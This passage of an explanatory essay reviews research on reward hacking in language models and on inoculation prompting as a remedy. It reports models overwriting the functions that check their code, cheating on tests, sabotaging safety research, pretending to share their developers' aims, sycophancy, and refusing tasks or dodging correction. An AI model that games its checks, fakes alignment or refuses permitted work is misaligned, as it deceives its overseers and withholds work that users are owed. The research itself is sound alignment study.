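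The experiment did not include training on the answers without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test. It covered only one kind of coding task, and it trained on selected examples instead of using reinforcement learning. The researchers doubt that this mechanism explains why leading models cheat. Still, their result is good evidence that selecting for correct outcomes does not always select for good reasons.

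*Steering RL Training* found a smaller effect of the same kind with actual rewards. The researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, for solving programming problems, but a loophole let it replace the function that checked its work. Without any safeguard, the trained model cheated on 79 per cent of test problems. When the researchers used a perfect detector to remove every successful cheat from training, cheating fell to 0.9 per cent. However, the model increasingly tried to replace the checking function while also giving correct answers. The detector did not count these attempts as cheats. Subtracting points for each cheat worked slightly better and kept the cheating rate near zero.

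Someone who saw only the results could not tell which of the two soup carriers had hoped to trip. A language model's written reasoning gives a developer something more to examine, though it is not always a reliable guide to what the model will do.

### Asking for the unwanted act

The instruction to cheat had a large effect in the experiment with perfect labels. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can use this effect. If training examples contain an unwanted behaviour, the developer adds an instruction that explicitly asks for it, then removes the instruction after training. The behaviour in the examples is unchanged, but the model in them is now following an instruction.

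In one test, Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B, a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, on coding examples in which every answer was a cheat. The model learned to cheat when the examples used ordinary requests, but it cheated less and wrote more correct solutions when they used "inoculation prompts", which asked for code that would pass only the visible test. Two of the four inoculation prompts made the model better at programming than it was before training, probably because the examples also taught it to follow instructions and write code in the right form. Four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well.

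The method also reduced toxic replies, agreement with users' wrong answers, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. It did not substantially impair the models' learning of the skills the researchers wanted.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes inoculation as "explaining away". The pressure on a model to change is roughly ln(p/q), where p is how common a behaviour is in the training data and q is how likely the model already was to produce it. Suppose 90 per cent of the examples cheat. If the model cheats 1 per cent of the time under ordinary requests, the pressure is ln(0.9/0.01), or 4.5. If a request to cheat raises that rate to 60 per cent, the pressure is only ln(0.9/0.6), or 0.4, because the instruction already accounts for most of the cheating.

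On this account, prompts that elicit more of a behaviour before training should protect better against it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, no prompt made the untrained model cheat, so they could not use this measure to choose a prompt, although some prompts worked.

Small changes in an instruction's wording can change its effect. Telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced its later tendency to agree with wrong answers, while "respond as if" worked far less well. According to a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

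### The same cheating with different consequences

These experiments mostly tested whether inoculation stops a model from learning the unwanted act. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. As later replications describe the study, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not develop this wider misbehaviour. This was the most reliable of the remedies tested.

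This is the inoculation result most relevant to intentions, because the act and the reward were the same in both conditions and only the description of the situation differed. One explanation is that training a model to cheat against its developers' wishes makes it more like a character who would do that, and who would misbehave elsewhere too. On this explanation, a model that has permission can learn to cheat without that change in character.

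Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They rewarded it for passing 103 coding problems, which it could do by cheating. In the runs where it learned to cheat, its cheating rate rose to nearly 100 per cent. They then averaged ten measures of misaligned behaviour, including willingness to blackmail someone or frame a colleague in invented scenarios. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models inoculated with a prompt that presented cheating as acceptable scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

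Jose and Stastny also tried to achieve the same effect before the reward training, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents, such as articles explaining that cheating helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model seemed to accept this view, since it described cheating favourably, defended the view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But after the reward training, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than those of any model that had learned to cheat without the documents. Prompts that presented cheating as acceptable could still reduce the misalignment, although one worked unreliably.

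The documents did have an effect when they linked cheating to particular ethical views that the model had not associated with it before. Models that learned to cheat then also adopted those views. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. A model's stated opinion of an act can therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from performing it.

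Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute got less clear results. Their models also learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour varied from model to model. Among the runs in which they described the possible cheats to the models, the most misaligned gave misaligned answers only 4.0 to 6.4 per cent of the time on average. They compared six versions of the prompt, and models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates in two of the tests. Each version had only one training run, so this could be chance, but it does not support the claim that inoculation reliably helps.

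In *Steering RL Training*, inoculation gave modest protection against learning to cheat. Some runs rarely cheated in the test, while others cheated almost every time. The prompt that protected best also harmed the model's programming ability the most.

### Does permission do the work?

If inoculation works because the model understands that an act is permitted, its effect should depend on what the prompt means. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by Tan and colleagues, which shares its main title with the paper by Wichers and colleagues, found evidence that it does. The researchers trained models on insecure code, which can make them misbehave on unrelated topics. Prompts that described the behaviour prevented this, but an irrelevant prompt and a placebo written to closely resemble an effective prompt did not.

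Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, proposed another explanation for part of the effect. If every training example contains the same sentence, a model may learn to show the behaviour the examples teach only when that sentence is present. Removing the sentence for the test would then make the unwanted behaviour disappear, whatever the sentence meant.

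Researchers repeated seven earlier set-ups with irrelevant sentences, such as facts about honey or the planet Venus. In most of the set-ups, at least one irrelevant sentence moderately or strongly suppressed some of what the model had learned. One set-up showed the opposite effect, and another was inconclusive. Inoculation prompts also often suppressed the behaviour that the developer wanted to keep. Rewording the prompt thousands of times, so that no fixed sentence remained, often restored that behaviour, but usually restored some of the unwanted behaviour too.

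Each result came from a single training run, and Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of the effect any fixed prompt would produce, regardless of its meaning. They still think that inoculation, when it works well, depends mainly on the prompt's meaning, and the placebo result supports this view.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest why some prompts are better than others at confining what a model learns. They suggest that a model has a default character, roughly that of a helpful assistant, which influences its behaviour in every context, so training under a prompt that evokes this character changes the model everywhere, while training under a prompt that evokes a very different one has a more local effect. Across 120 trained models, the further a prompt moved a model's internal state from its default, the more the new behaviour stayed with that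 prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two models they used. They also developed a training method that keeps the default character unchanged, which reduced cheating from 42–55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent.

Neither account requires a model to understand permission, and the method in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) doesn't either. It replaces the prompt with a small, removable addition to the model. This addition already produces the unwanted behaviour, and it can keep the rest of the model from learning that behaviour without any statement that the behaviour is allowed.

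Other experiments tested what happens when a later prompt resembles the one from training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the setting in which bad behaviour belonged. Prompts that negated the training prompt often still brought the bad behaviour back, although the strength of the effect varied a lot between runs. The model seems to have learned something closer to "misbehave when this word appears" than to "misbehave only when this is allowed", because a prompt meaning the opposite should have stopped a model that had learned the second rule.

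In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts revived a behaviour most strongly when they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. This similarity predicted the behaviour better than similarity of wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models.

Inoculation therefore tends to hide a behaviour instead of removing it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* proposes mixing in examples without the inoculation prompt, so that the model also learns to behave as wanted in ordinary contexts. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tested models trained in this way on bad advice and other unwanted traits. When they typed the training prompt back in, 12 to 32 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Replacing the prompt with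 an invented token that users cannot type reduced the rate to 8 per cent or less. Their method failed to prevent harassment or agreement with wrong answers, and they conclude that it stops users from triggering the behaviour but does not remove it from the model.

According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has used inoculation in some of the riskier training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup safeguard for Claude Mythos Preview.

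### Stated purposes and actual ones

Inoculation can also change what a model does without giving it the aim the developer wanted. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* studied models that had learned to agree with users' wrong answers. When the researchers placed the inoculation prompt after the user's message in training, agreement fell by an average of 20.9 percentage points, but the models corrected the user in fewer than 0.6 per cent of cases. Instead, they refused the task, gave no usable answer, or seemed to disagree while keeping the user's mistake. A developer who measured only agreement would have counted this as progress towards honesty.

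In these experiments, the prompt describes what the developer wants or allows, and the written reasoning describes what the model is supposedly trying to do. The process that produces the answer may match neither. MacDiarmid and colleagues, and Jose and Stastny, changed the stated purpose and found that the same act then had different effects on later behaviour. This shows that a reward's effect depends on the context in which a model earns it, not only on its value. The results do not show that the model had a good intention in one case and a bad one in the other.

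A researcher could apply Ward and colleagues' test of intention by telling a trained model that its code has already passed and will earn full marks, then checking whether it still tampers with the tests. If it stopped, it had probably been tampering in order to pass. If it continued, tampering might have become a habit, or the model might not have believed the researcher. Running the test on models trained with and without a prompt permitting them to cheat would show whether the prompt had changed what they were trying to do or only the situations in which they did it.
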